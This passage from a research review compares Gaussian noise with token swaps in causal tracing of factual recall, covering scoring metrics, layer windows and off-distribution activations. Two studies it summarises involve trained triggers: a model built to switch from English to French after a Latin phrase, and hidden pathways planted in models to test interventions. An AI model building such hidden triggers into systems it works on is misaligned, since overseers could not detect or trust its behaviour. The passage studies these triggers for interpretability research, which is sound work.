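*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) applied noise tracing to SpiritLM, which handles both speech and text, and to the Llama 2 model it is built on. With written prompts, both models showed strong effects at the subject, especially in the middle MLPs. The effects in SpiritLM were much weaker and more spread out when the prompts were spoken.

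These studies show that the noise result is not limited to GPT-2. But they don't include a subject swap, so they can't show whether the gap between Gaussian noise and token replacement also appears in newer models.

A few later studies compare noise with other methods. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the subject in GPT-2 XL with a learned value and reports that this locates the relevant components more precisely than noise does. Zhang and Nanda's swap flattened the middle-layer peak, so replacing noise with another method doesn't always have the same effect. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) uses STR for text in models that combine images and language, but it compares noise only with swapping in an image that differs in one concept, and that comparison doesn't test the recall of facts from text.

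*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest comparison on a more recent language model. It studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a particular nine-token Latin phrase. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the phrase's embeddings with either Gaussian noise or the embeddings of common English words such as "the" and "of", then restored the residual stream at the phrase's last token. They did this for 30 prompts, with five random draws each.

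At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two corruptions agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, where the model is still combining the nine tokens, restoring the state recovered 1% of the lost preference for French under noise and 47% with ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues think that noise damages the other eight positions so badly that later attention heads can't finish combining the tokens, even when the ninth is clean. They also write that noise inflates recovery in early layers, but recovery at layer 3 was clearly lower under noise.

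This experiment doesn't test factual recall, and random common words are not a matched subject. Still, a model also has to combine several tokens in its early layers when it processes a long name. Choe and colleagues found that the attention effect in Qwen was concentrated in the fourth layer, about as deep as the layers where the two corruptions disagreed in Gaperon. The claim about Qwen's early attention is therefore worth testing again with another real subject.

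## How much of the gap comes from the metric and the window?

Zhang and Nanda found higher peaks with Gaussian noise (GN) than with symmetric token replacement (STR). But the size of that gap also depends on the metric used to score each patch and on how many layers the patch restores. A small invented model illustrates the effect of the metric alone.

### Two carriers

Suppose a model has two identical parts, called carriers, and each adds 3 to the logit of its subject's city. With the Eiffel Tower in the prompt, "Paris" has a logit of 6 and every other token, including "Rome", has a logit of 0. The vocabulary has 20 tokens besides the two cities, and each token with a logit of 0 adds 1 to the softmax total. The clean probability of "Paris" is therefore *e*⁶/(*e*⁶ + 1 + 20), or about 0.95.

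Noise that silences both carriers leaves every logit at 0, and "Paris" falls to 1/22, or 0.05. Restoring one carrier raises its logit to 3:

$$P(\text{Paris}) = \frac{e^3}{e^3+1+20} \approx 0.49$$

The effect of the patch is about 0.44.

Now swap the tower for the Colosseum instead. Both carriers add 3 to "Rome", and "Paris" falls to 0.002. Restoring one carrier takes 3 away from "Rome" and gives 3 to "Paris", so the cities are tied:

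$$P(\text{Paris}) = \frac{e^3}{e^3+e^3+20} \approx 0.33$$

With the swap, the effect is about 0.33. The carrier has the same function in both cases, but after the swap some of the probability goes to "Rome" instead of "Paris".

The normalised logit difference is 0.5 with both noise and token replacement. Under noise, the patch moves the logit difference from 0 to 3, half of the way to the clean run's value of 6. Under token replacement, the patch moves it from −6 to 0, which is also half of the way to 6.

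The gap in probability grows if each part does less. Split the same 6 logits among six carriers that add 1 each, and restore some of them:

| Carriers restored | Effect on P(Paris), noise | Effect on P(Paris), swap | Normalised logit difference, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 0.069 | 0.014 | 0.17 |
| 2 of 6 | 0.215 | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.443 | 0.331 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.677 | 0.664 | 0.67 |

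With one carrier restored, the effect is five times as large under noise as after the swap, but with four restored the two are nearly equal. Competition alone could therefore account for a GN peak two to five times as high as the STR peak, if the metric were probability and the restored layers carried a small share of the answer. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda also found the weaker STR peak in logit difference, where competition has no effect in this model.

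The table also shows that measuring in probability gives a sharper map than measuring in logit difference. Three carriers have three times the effect of one in logit difference, about six times in probability under noise, and about 24 times in probability after a swap. Heimersheim and Nanda show the same pattern in a real model. When they patched GPT-2 Medium on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, logit difference rose modestly around layer 17, while probability jumped.

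This affects the finding that STR gives the last subject token more weight, relative to the middle subject tokens, than GN does. Switching from logit difference to probability multiplies the ratio of last-token to middle-token weight by about 3.5 under STR and by 2.3 under GN, which is the direction the invented model predicts. Some of the extra weight measured in probability may therefore come from competition. The logit-difference ratios, 1.22 under STR and 0.77 under GN, are better evidence for a real difference between the tokens, though a smaller one.

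### What a normalised score compares

Zhang and Nanda divide each logit-difference effect by a gap that averages about 13.7 logits under STR and is probably at most half that under GN. A peak of 0.1 is therefore about 1.4 logits under STR but probably no more than 0.7 under GN.

A patch has more to undo after token replacement than after Gaussian noise, so there is no reason to expect it to improve the logit difference by the same amount under both. Restoring one carrier improved the logit difference by 6 after token replacement and by 3 after noise.

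We can make this more general by treating the logit difference as a sum of contributions. Let $D$ be its average in the clean runs and $d$ the part that comes from one component. After a swap, the component favours the other answer just as much on average, so it contributes $-d$, and restoring it gains $2d$ out of a gap of $2D$. After noise, the component still contributes some remainder $n$, and the whole model has a remainder $N$. The normalised scores are

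$$\text{STR: } \frac{2d}{2D} = \frac{d}{D} \qquad\qquad \text{GN: } \frac{d-n}{D-N}$$

The GN and STR scores are equal if noise removes the same fraction of the component's contribution as of the total logit difference. The GN score is higher only if noise removes a larger fraction of the component's contribution. For example, if noise removes half of the total logit difference but all of the middle MLPs' contribution, their GN score will be twice their STR score.

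A factor of five is harder to get this way. If noise removes half of the total logit difference, it would have to remove two and a half times what the MLPs contribute, which means the noisy MLPs would push the model towards the wrong answer. This could happen, but Zhang and Nanda don't report the logit difference in their noisy runs, so we can't tell how much the noise removed. The contributions of real components also don't simply add up, because a transformer rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, and whatever an MLP adds at "Tower" reaches the output only through later attention.

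The result can also depend on whether each patch's gain is divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences before or after averaging over prompts. Noise may do very little damage to an individual prompt. If it lowers the logit difference only from 5 to 4.5, a patch that gains 0.25 gets a score of 0.5. Dividing before averaging gives such prompts a lot of influence. They occur mainly under noise, because the STR gap is the same in both directions within a pair of prompts and is large if the model knows both facts.

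So a GN peak three times as high as an STR peak means that the same layers repaired three times as large a share of the damage. Because GN and STR cause different kinds of damage, it doesn't mean that the layers did three times as much.

Comparisons between studies need the same caution because studies scale effects differently. Meng and colleagues report effects in raw percentage points, and their MLP effect of 6.6 points is about 35% of the total effect of 18.6 points. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) divides the effect for each fact by the drop in probability that noise caused. In its maps, a fact to which the model assigns a low probability can count as much as one to which it assigns a high probability, while high-probability facts dominate Meng and colleagues' averages.

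Logit difference also has a weakness, which is more serious after a swap. The score rises if the logit for "Paris" goes up or the logit for "Rome" goes down. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model will often lower the wrong answer's logit, because the corrupted run strongly favours that answer. In the model with two carriers, suppose a patch knocks out one carrier after the swap and restores nothing. The logit for "Rome" drops from 6 to 3 and the patch scores 0.25, although the probability of "Paris" is still only 0.02. Under noise the same patch scores 0, because there is no "Rome" signal to destroy.

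This error inflates STR scores, so it can't be why the STR peak is low. But it could make a peak less visible if patches at many layers weakened the wrong answer without strengthening the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately, which would show whether that happened here.

### When the answer is already near zero

Replacing tokens often leaves the original answer with very little probability. A component that hurts the answer can then barely lower that probability, so a researcher who measures probability may miss the component.

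Zhang and Nanda demonstrate this with a grammatical task. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out which attention heads the model uses for this, and had found two that make the correct name less likely, 10.7 and 11.10 (the layer, then the head's number within it).

For STR, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. For GN, they added noise to that token. They restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

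Token replacement left the original answer with a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was −0.027, so a head had to remove nine tenths of the remaining probability to be detected. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, about three quarters of what was left, and Zhang and Nanda's test did not detect it. Noise left the answer with a probability of 0.13, and the test then detected both harmful heads. With logit difference as the metric, it detected both under either corruption.

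In a harsher test, Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, which left the original answer with a probability of 0.0005. They could still detect both harmful heads using logit difference, but neither using probability.

Measuring probability can also miss helpful heads. In another version of the experiment, Zhang and Nanda changed only the first two names and looked for three heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they swapped tokens, they found one of the three with probability and all three with logit difference. This fits the first row of the table above, where a useful carrier barely raises the probability of "Paris" from near zero.

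Noise doesn't always avoid the problem. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the first two names and used probability as the metric, they found all three helpful heads but neither of the harmful ones. Noise can also push a fact's probability close to zero, as in an example from Hase and colleagues where the probability that the Space Needle is in Seattle fell from 0.923 to 0.001.

For factual recall, a probability map made with STR can therefore show where the model promotes "Paris" but miss where it suppresses it. The probability floor cuts off only negative effects, so it doesn't directly lower a positive peak. But it makes effects elsewhere on the map look smaller than they are, and a negative dip next to a peak would be hard to see.

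### Restoring several layers at once

Zhang and Nanda find a clear difference between their Gaussian noise and token replacement curves only when they restore several MLPs together, so much of the dispute is about what restoring a window of layers adds to restoring single layers.

To measure this, they restored each MLP separately at the last subject token and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. They then compared the highest sum in the middle layers with the highest effect from restoring the same number of layers together. These are the results with noise and probability, the combination that Meng and colleagues used:

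| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by summed peak |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

For other combinations of corruption, metric and window size, Zhang and Nanda report that the joint peak is typically at least 20% higher than the sum.

Measuring effects in probability can produce this excess even if the layers don't interact. In the model with six carriers, restoring one under noise has an effect of 0.069, so two separate effects add up to 0.138. Restoring two together gives 0.215, or 1.55 times as much. Restoring three together gives 2.1 times the sum of three separate effects. The carriers add independently to the logit, so the excess comes entirely from converting logits to probabilities.

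So the ratios of 1.40 to 1.75 don't prove that the MLPs work together. The better evidence is that Zhang and Nanda also typically find an excess of at least 20% when they include logit difference, a metric that would show no excess if contributions simply added up. They suggest two reasons for the excess.

Restoring a window of layers blocks corrupted information. If a researcher restores only the MLP output at layer 15, the MLPs at layers 16 to 19 still receive a mostly corrupted stream and add corrupted vectors to it, which may cancel part of what layer 15 contributed. Restoring the MLP outputs at all five layers prevents this, because each MLP then adds its clean vector regardless of its input.

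Several layers may also do something together that none of them can do alone. For example, later attention might pick up the city from the "Tower" token only once enough layers have added to it. Restoring one layer would then have almost no effect, while restoring five could have a large one.

These reasons have different consequences for the claim that facts are recalled in middle layers. If the layers have to work together, the claim still holds for them as a group. This is close to the proposal by Meng and colleagues that the outputs of the middle MLPs add up and no single layer is special. But if a window mostly works by blocking corrupted vectors, a peak partly shows where corrupted MLPs do the most harm, and the model need not retrieve the fact at those layers in an ordinary run.

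The width of the window can also change where the peak appears. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, using noise and several window sizes. A window of ten layers is cut short near the first and last layers. Counting from 1, the value they plot at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the value at layer 1 comes from restoring only five layers. This favours layer 5 over the four layers before it. When they made the window smaller, peaks moved from around layer 5 towards layer 1, and from around layer 24 towards layer 28.

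They attribute most of this movement to the cut-off windows. This can't have created the peak at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, because a full window of ten layers fits easily there. The effect matters more in shallower models like GPT-J, where ten layers are more than a third of the network.

Even with windows of five, the facts in GPT-J peaked in different places, many of them in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At least in this model, then, Meng and colleagues' averages obscure a large variation between facts, and this variation appears under noise alone.

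Hase and colleagues also counted the facts whose effect was concentrated in a few layers, meaning that at most three layers besides the peak had at least half the peak effect. Only 74 of the 652 facts, about 11%, qualified. The other 89% aren't necessarily spread widely through the model, because the window can make a concentrated effect look spread out. Suppose one layer in the middle of the model carried a fact alone. All five windows containing that layer would show the full effect, so four layers besides the peak would count, one more than the test allows. Testing single layers would avoid this problem, if the effects were large enough to measure.

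The size of single-layer effects depends partly on the corruption. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* reports these effects for attention at the last token of the prompt in GPT-2 XL. When a learned value replaced the subject, restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered more than 8% of the lost probability. Restoring layers 30 to 34 together recovered up to 42.6%, while windows of five layers under noise peaked at 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the learned value and 7.0% with noise.

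The higher peak is partly a result of the method, because the replacement value is trained to maximize the probability the model recovers once the component under test is restored. This also makes the low values more informative. If layers 15 to 23 recover almost nothing even with a replacement trained to maximize their recovery, the 7.0% under noise probably doesn't mean that they carry much of the answer.

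These numbers show that small, spread-out effects under noise can hide a few layers with larger ones. They are about attention at the late site, so they don't show that single MLPs would stand out at "Tower" with a better corruption. Still, the noise may be part of why Meng and colleagues found negligible effects for single layers, which they took as a sign that information builds up gradually.

Zhang and Nanda's first reason for the excess suggests how noise could raise a windowed peak in particular. If the MLPs add more harmful vectors for a noisy name than for another real one, a window that blocks those vectors repairs more damage under noise. The GN peak would then be higher even if both corruptions removed the same fact. Comparing joint effects with summed effects in logit difference, separately for GN and STR, would test this. A larger excess under GN would suggest that the extra height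 comes from how the unrestored MLPs respond to noise.

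## Does noise push the model off its training distribution?

GPT-2 XL learned to process the embeddings of real tokens, but Gaussian noise corruption (GN) gives it embeddings that don't match any real token. Zhang and Nanda suspect that this partly explains why GN and symmetric token replacement (STR) produce different maps. Noise may put the model off-distribution, so that its components receive inputs unlike those in training and may stop working normally. STR avoids this problem because its corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", is ordinary text.

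### The geometry of a noisy embedding

An embedding in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates. For a rough calculation, assume that each coordinate varies independently around zero with standard deviation σ. An embedding then has a length of about √1600 σ = 40σ. Noise of three standard deviations is a vector about 120σ long, and in so many dimensions it is almost perpendicular to the embedding. By Pythagoras, their sum has length

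$$\sqrt{40^2+120^2}\,\sigma \approx 126\sigma$$

which is 3.16 times the original length. The cosine of the angle between the noisy and original embeddings is 40/126, or about 0.32. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.) The same calculation works for other amounts of noise:

| Noise, in standard deviations | Length relative to the original | Cosine with the original | Angle |
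|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 3 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 72° |

Gaussian noise of one standard deviation hardly affected recall in the 2022 tests, even though, by this estimate, it rotates each embedding by 45 degrees.

A cosine of 0.32 is still high for 1,600 dimensions. Two unrelated embeddings typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√1600 = 0.025, and the highest expected by chance across GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens is only about 0.11. A researcher with the embedding table could therefore almost always identify the original token by finding the embedding with the highest cosine to the noisy one. The noise leaves the subject identifiable in principle, but the model can't identify it because it wasn't trained to filter out noise like this.

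Two unrelated embeddings are about 57σ apart, so noise moves an embedding about twice as far as swapping it for another token does. The noisy embedding is unusual because it weakly resembles the original token and no other token in the vocabulary, not because it is far from the original. A swap produces the embedding of a real token.

Layer normalisation removes the extra length. Before each attention layer and each MLP, GPT-2 subtracts the average of the 1,600 coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The noisy vector therefore reaches the attention layer or MLP at roughly the usual size. The division doesn't change the vector's direction, though, so the part from the original token shrinks to about a third of its usual size, and the rest of the vector is noise.

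Each component normalises only its own input, while the residual stream keeps the extra length, so whatever the first layers add at that position makes up a smaller share of the next component's input. A footnote in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice et al., 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a block of layers in a model that normalises this way does little more to a very long activation than add a constant vector. The noise in causal tracing is far from that extreme, and its share of the stream should fall as later layers add more. If anything, the extra length should make a restored MLP output less effective under GN, so it doesn't explain the higher GN peak.

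Real embeddings violate the assumptions in this calculation. Their mean is not zero, so even unrelated tokens have a positive cosine, and tokens with similar meanings can be much closer. Suppose two embeddings of equal length have a cosine of $c$. The noise makes the wrong token the better match only if it pushes towards that token by more than $9.4\sqrt{1-c}$ standard deviations. This threshold is 6.7 when $c$ is 0.5 and 3.0 when $c$ is 0.9, so mistakes would be rare. When $c$ is 0.99, it falls to 0.94, and the wrong token would win about one time in six.

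Real embeddings also vary more in some directions than in others, while ordinary noise is equally strong in all of them. In a direction where embeddings have a tenth of the average spread, the noise is 30 times as large as the embeddings' own spread. If the model uses such directions to distinguish one landmark from another, the overall cosine of 0.32 understates the damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* sets the noise in each coordinate to three times that coordinate's standard deviation, which corrects for unequal spread across coordinates but ignores correlations between them.

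### What noise does to a known circuit

An unusual input need not break anything. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of breakdown in GPT-2 Small, using the task in which John gives Mary a book, which researchers call indirect object identification. These are the main steps in the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found:

1. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat.
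2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring this signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads at the end of the prompt attend to the other name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Both corruptions change only the second "John", and the swap replaces it with "Mary". Across 500 clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. The swap kept this pattern but reversed the two names. After noise, the name movers put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda interpret this split as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information.

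But a mechanism that is working normally might divide its attention in the same way. If nothing in the prompt indicates which name is repeated, the name movers have no input that would favor one name over the other. A useful control would be a prompt with a third name, such as "John and Mary went to the office, Alice gave a book to", which Heimersheim and Nanda list as a possible corruption for this task. This prompt is ordinary English and repeats no name. If the name movers divide their attention there too, the result under noise shows only that information is missing.

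In a second test, Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads from the clean run and measured the normalised logit difference, where 1 means complete repair. The difference was 1.04 after the token swap and 0.49 after noise. The name movers' attention also returned almost to normal after the swap but not after noise. The restored heads carry the signal about the repeated name, so a lack of that signal can't be limiting the repair. Zhang and Nanda suspect that more corrupted information reaches the name movers by other routes after noise.

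This could happen without any off-distribution effect. The swap leaves a common first name in the sentence, while noise also obscures that the word is a name. Under noise, other routes to the name movers may therefore lack information that the swap preserved. Replacing "John" with a real word that isn't a name would help to separate these explanations, though the resulting sentence would also be odd.

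The third anomaly is head 0.10, in the model's first layer. Wang and colleagues found that it helps with the task by attending from the second "John" to the first and signaling the repetition. Under noise, restoring its clean output made the model's answer worse. Zhang and Nanda identified the head as harmful when they measured probability or KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run. The effect on logit difference was also negative, but smaller. None of this happened with STR. The head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise, which makes sense because the head receives the noisy embedding almost directly.

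Despite these anomalies, GN and STR detected mostly the same heads. With logit difference as the metric, GN detected every head that STR did, plus 3.0, a duplicate-token head. With probability, GN again detected 3.0 but missed one S-inhibition head and one name mover that STR detected. Every detected head belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names instead and measured logit difference, GN and STR detected exactly the same heads.

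### Noisier maps in two other tasks

Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-2 Small on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 45. They added noise to "45" or replaced it with "01", then restored one attention head at a time. They write that the two corruptions detected mostly different heads and that noise gave "extremely noisy" results. Their own list of detections shows more agreement. These are the heads whose restoration helped:

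| Metric | Found with both | Only with STR | Only with GN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 7.10, 9.1, 10.4 | 6.9, 8.11 | 0.9, 8.10 |
| Probability | 7.10, 9.1 | 8.11 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.11, 8.8 |
| KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 9.1 | 8.11 | 5.5, 6.1, 7.11, 8.8 |

With every metric, noise detected more than half of the heads that STR detected. It always missed head 8.11, which earlier studies of the task had also identified, and it detected several heads that STR did not. Noise also gave conflicting results for head 6.1, which appears helpful when measured by probability but harmful when measured by logit difference.

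In the third task, a four-layer model without MLPs completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of the function's next argument. Earlier work had found that heads 3.0 and 3.6 move this name to the output. Both corruptions detected these two heads with every metric, and when the metric was probability, they detected no others at the end of the prompt. Their results differed most with logit difference. With that metric, STR found four helpful heads at the end of the prompt, while GN found seven, along with four harmful heads at the end of the prompt and two early heads at other positions.

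In these tasks, Gaussian noise (GN) usually identifies the components with the strongest effects but also highlights doubtful ones around them. This is a reason to distrust small peaks in a GN map, but a weaker reason to doubt the large peak in the middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL.

In the indirect-object task, restoration was less effective under GN than under token replacement (0.49 against 1.04), but in factual recall, restoring the middle MLPs is more effective under GN. The first result is expected if noise breaks the model. The second needs a further explanation, because a breakdown would more naturally lower the peak than raise it. One possibility is that noisy MLPs add harmful vectors, which a window of clean outputs then blocks.

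Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and ask for further work on the off-distribution hypothesis. They write that noise could "conceivably" produce illusory results, but they don't claim that it did so for factual recall. They tested the hypothesis only on attention heads in the indirect-object task, not on the MLPs that process a landmark's name.

### Swapped prompts also produce unusual states

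Defenders of noise can reply that STR keeps only the corrupted run natural. In the patched run, five MLPs at the last subject token add what they computed for the Eiffel Tower to a residual stream that otherwise describes the Colosseum. No prompt would normally produce this mixture. Restoring the whole residual stream at that token makes the vector itself natural, but attention at later positions still receives the Eiffel Tower state alongside the other tokens of "The Colosseum".

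In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in a simple setting that combining parts of two natural activations can produce one outside the natural range. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin, and two of them lie on its edge at $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. A patch that takes the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ produces $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. They also show that among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes always contain the patched activation. Restoring an MLP output replaces one term of a sum instead of one coordinate, so the proof doesn't apply directly, but the combination can leave the natural range in the same way.

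They also measured the problem in language models for three common ways of changing an activation. One adds the average difference between two conditions. Another replaces the activation with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of a few learned features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), exchanges learned directions between two inputs. With all three, the changed activations were farther from natural activations than natural activations were from each other. They did not run a new test of Gaussian noise, but cite Zhang and Nanda's attention results.

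STR also produces some off-distribution states, as the reply shows, but that doesn't make the two corruptions equal. After a swap, the patch is the only unnatural intervention, and the indirect effect compares the patched run with a natural baseline. Under GN, the baseline is already unnatural, and the patch then mixes clean and noisy states. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly write that patching between two real prompts tends to take the model less far off-distribution than ablation does.

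### How models respond to altered activations

More recent studies suggest that a language model tends to absorb small changes to its activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs (2024)* mixed residual-stream activations from two prompts in varying proportions after the first layer. The output hardly changed over most of the range but switched quickly at a boundary, and there was typically just one boundary between the two prompts. The boundaries were absent in untrained models and became sharper with training.

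If the same happens at a subject's name, a state that mixes the tower and the Colosseum will often behave like one or the other, so the mixed states under STR are less worrying. It would also help explain why restoring one MLP has so little effect. Restoring a single clean output may leave the stream on the Colosseum's side of the boundary, while restoring a window of five moves it to the tower's side.

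*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that how strongly a model resists a change to an activation depends on the change's direction as well as its size. The study separates the two by rotating the activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed. Its finding is consistent with an earlier result by Gurnee, described in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). Replacing an early activation with its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector equally far from the original. Random changes may have fairly little effect for their size, which could be why causal tracing needs so much noise.

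Finlayson and colleagues give the most detailed evidence so far, from experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared natural activations with synthetic ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. Natural activations usually grew in length as they passed through a block of layers, while synthetic ones often shrank. At the layer where growth best separated the two, a natural activation grew more than a synthetic one in 96.5% to 99.7% of random pairs, depending on the model. A vector with the right mean and covariance can therefore behave quite differently from a real activation, and the same may be true of noise matched to the embeddings in this way.

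The difference faded as the synthetic activations passed through more layers. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, with each layer moving an unusual activation slightly closer to the region that natural ones occupy. They worked with hidden states rather than noisy embeddings, but a similar process could explain the results for Gaperon, where noise and ordinary words gave very different recoveries at layer 3 and almost the same ones from layer 7 on. For causal tracing, it would mean that noise is most disruptive in the first layers. By layer 16, the residual stream might look fairly natural again but represent no particular subject.

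Another of their findings suggests why restored MLPs could have more effect under GN. Finlayson and colleagues found a barrier between two natural activations, a zone where a small change in the input makes a large difference to the output. Layers push activations on either side of it apart. Pairs of synthetic activations generally had no such barrier. After a token swap, clean MLP outputs about the Eiffel Tower may therefore have to push the residual stream over a barrier that keeps it with the Colosseum. A noisy stream may be easier to move, so the same outputs would recover more of the answer.

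This is speculative, since Finlayson and colleagues didn't restore any activations or study factual recall. Researchers could test it by mixing clean MLP outputs into the corrupted run in increasing amounts. If barriers explain the gap, the answer should return abruptly after a token swap and more smoothly after noise. If the two recovery curves have the same shape, barriers don't explain it.

### When an unusual state gives a misleading answer

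An unnatural activation doesn't necessarily lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless when it doesn't affect the computation being studied, for example because the next layer multiplies the changed direction by zero. They call it pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output during the intervention.

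In Grant and colleagues' small example, a circuit adds up the outputs of three units, and a positive total means class A. Natural class A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, natural class B inputs activate neither, and no natural input activates unit 3. Grant and colleagues then add the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs. Both totals become positive, 0.5 and 0.25, so the intervention seems to work. But the 0.5 comes entirely from unit 3, while the 0.25 comes from unit 1, which class A inputs do use. The output alone doesn't show this difference. In causal tracing, a restored activation could likewise bring back "Paris" partly through neurons that are inactive when the model answers an ordinary prompt.

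They also describe changes that look harmless in one context but alter the output in another. When they add a third class and a context signal to the example, the same intervention produces class A at low values of the signal and class C at values that would not normally produce it. They recommend testing an intervention in several contexts. For factual recall, this could mean phrasing the same question in several ways.

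Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from leaving the training distribution depends on the claim being made. However unusual a noisy run is, the experiment can show directly that the clean state at "Tower" can restore "Paris" in that run. But it supports the claim that middle MLPs retrieve the city when the model reads an ordinary sentence only if the patched run uses the model's normal mechanism.

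Comparing positions is one way to rule out general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for the confidence that Gemma 3 states in its answers, and concluded that generic disruption can't explain its results. Steering, patching and noise moved the activations about equally far from their normal values at two neighbouring positions, but the effects on stated confidence were very different between the two. Causal tracing partly controls for disruption in the same way, since every subject token receives noise of the same strength and restoration still works best at the last one. This supports the claim about the last subject token, but not the claim about which layers or components do the retrieval.

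However, an intervention's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether it worked for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful interventions depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on grammatical tasks and checked whether those that depended on a planted pathway were further from natural activations.

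On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures did worse than chance at distinguishing misleading successes from genuine ones in every model, because the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations. On the second task, subject-verb agreement, the same measures were at best slightly better than chance. The unusual length and direction of a noisy embedding therefore don't show whether the GN peak is misleading, and a natural-looking patch under STR can still mislead.

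Liu and Chen test an intervention by examining the MLP neurons that come after it. They record the range of each neuron's activation in natural runs that give the same answer, force the neurons to stay within those ranges during the intervention, and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test worked well when a planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range. It was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

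In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is mildly reassuring for swaps, because the interventions included copying a whole activation from one real prompt to another. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successful interventions on subject–verb agreement relied on neurons outside their normal range when Liu and Chen used a version of DAS that couldn't use the most likely genuine directions. They didn't test noisy embeddings or factual recall.

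A researcher could apply their method to causal tracing fairly directly, by restoring the middle MLPs at "Tower" and keeping every later neuron within the range it has when GPT-2 XL answers "Paris" to ordinary prompts. If the restored answer survived when the prompt was corrupted by a token swap but mostly vanished when it was corrupted by noise, the extra height of the GN peak would come from activity the model doesn't normally use. If the answer survived in both cases, the off-distribution explanation would be much weaker, although the test could still miss unusual combinations of individually normal activations.

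## What does each corruption remove, and what does it put in its place?

Noise and token replacement could give different maps even if noise never broke the model. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum changes the information that distinguishes the two landmarks but preserves what they have in common. Noise can damage the shared information too. Restoring an activation then recovers different information in each corrupted run, so the two maps measure different things.

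### What a swap leaves in place

In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "America". Patching between these prompts finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses components that respond to political leaders in general or that make the answer a country, because their activations are the same in both runs.

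Before the model recalls a city, it may represent the Eiffel Tower as a building, as famous, and as something with a fixed location. The Colosseum shares these properties, so replacing one name with the other can't reveal where the model represents them.

Different replacements in the same prompt can also locate different information. In the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", replacing John with Alice and Mary with Bob throughout keeps the sentence structure, so patching finds where the model represents the names themselves. Replacing only the second "John" with "Mary" also changes which position holds the answer, so patching finds the components that track position as well.

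Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that counterfactual comparisons can miss causes entirely when several of them are each sufficient for the same effect. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the last words already indicate that the answer is a city, and the landmark may indicate this too. Neither noise nor token replacement changes the last words, so a component at "Tower" that indicates the answer is a city could be missing from both maps.

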